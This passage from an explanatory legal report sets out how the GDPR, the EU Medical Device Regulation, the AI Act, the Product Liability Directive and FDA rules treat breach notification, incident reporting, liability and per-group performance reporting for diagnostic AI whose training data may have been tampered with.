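The GDPR also treats the unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach. If an intruder changes an employee's template or the labels on identifiable patients' X-rays, the organisation must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the change is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. These rules don't cover truly anonymous training data.

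Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. A courier locked out by a face check could rely on this. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws heavily on it. It is not settled whether the same reasoning applies when a doctor defers to a screening model, and a hospital might argue that the doctor made the final decision.

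A separate directive on data in law enforcement covers police watchlists. It requires automated systems to log changes and deletions, so there should at least be a record if someone altered the gallery.

The duty to report incidents involving diagnostic software comes mainly from the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, within 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Serious incidents include harm that a malfunction caused indirectly or might have caused, so a delayed cancer diagnosis can qualify. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act requires separate reports from device makers only for breaches of fundamental rights.

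A patient who wants compensation has to show what went wrong, which is difficult when the fault lies in training data. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If a third party's attack contributed to the harm, that doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

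The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only for uses listed in Annex III. If a medical device misses a patient's cancer, the patient can't rely on this right.

### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device. A manufacturer has to report within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

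Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale and to provide a list of software components. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in June 2025, explains how to meet these requirements. The statute doesn't mention training data.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). It lists data poisoning among the threats a manufacturer should address and recommends reporting performance for separate patient groups. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the draft as a sign that the agency increasingly expects such testing. But the FDA's agenda lists the final version as still to come, on its B-list, and even final guidance only makes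 recommendations.

Retraining can require a new FDA review. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can have planned changes approved in advance. A manufacturer whose plan covers retraining on corrected labels could restore a lost class sooner than one that has to apply for approval after the incident.

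### Who has to report results for each class or group

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare their system's accuracy and the metrics they used, but it doesn't prescribe sensitivity for each class. A provider could try to declare only an average over 40 diseases, although a regulator might reject that metric as irrelevant. Annex IV does require the technical documentation to give the degree of accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Authorities can see this documentation, but buyers receive group results in the instructions only "when appropriate".

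The clearest binding rule on testing performance by group is the US FDA's regulation on radiology software that detects and characterises disease (21 CFR 892.2090). It requires test sets to include enough cases from each important subset to estimate performance on that subset.

| Text | Results for each class | Results for each group | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Left open | Required in technical documentation | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
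| Medical Device Regulation | Evidence for each intended use, format left open | Left open | In force |
| GDPR | Not required | Not required | In force |
| FDA rule on radiology software | Left open | Required for important subsets of cases | In force |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Left open | Recommended | Draft |

Some of the patient data needed to calculate results by group, such as ethnicity, is legally sensitive. The European Union's 2026 amendment therefore lets providers and operators use such data to find and correct bias when no alternative would work. Operators are not required to do this, but if they do, they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Deletion could destroy evidence if an attack caused the bias, so an operator should agree with its data protection authority on what it may keep.

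If the law does not specify how test results must be broken down, a buyer can specify it in the contract. A hospital, for example, can ask for the sensitivity for every disease and patient group, the number of cases behind each figure, and new results after every update.
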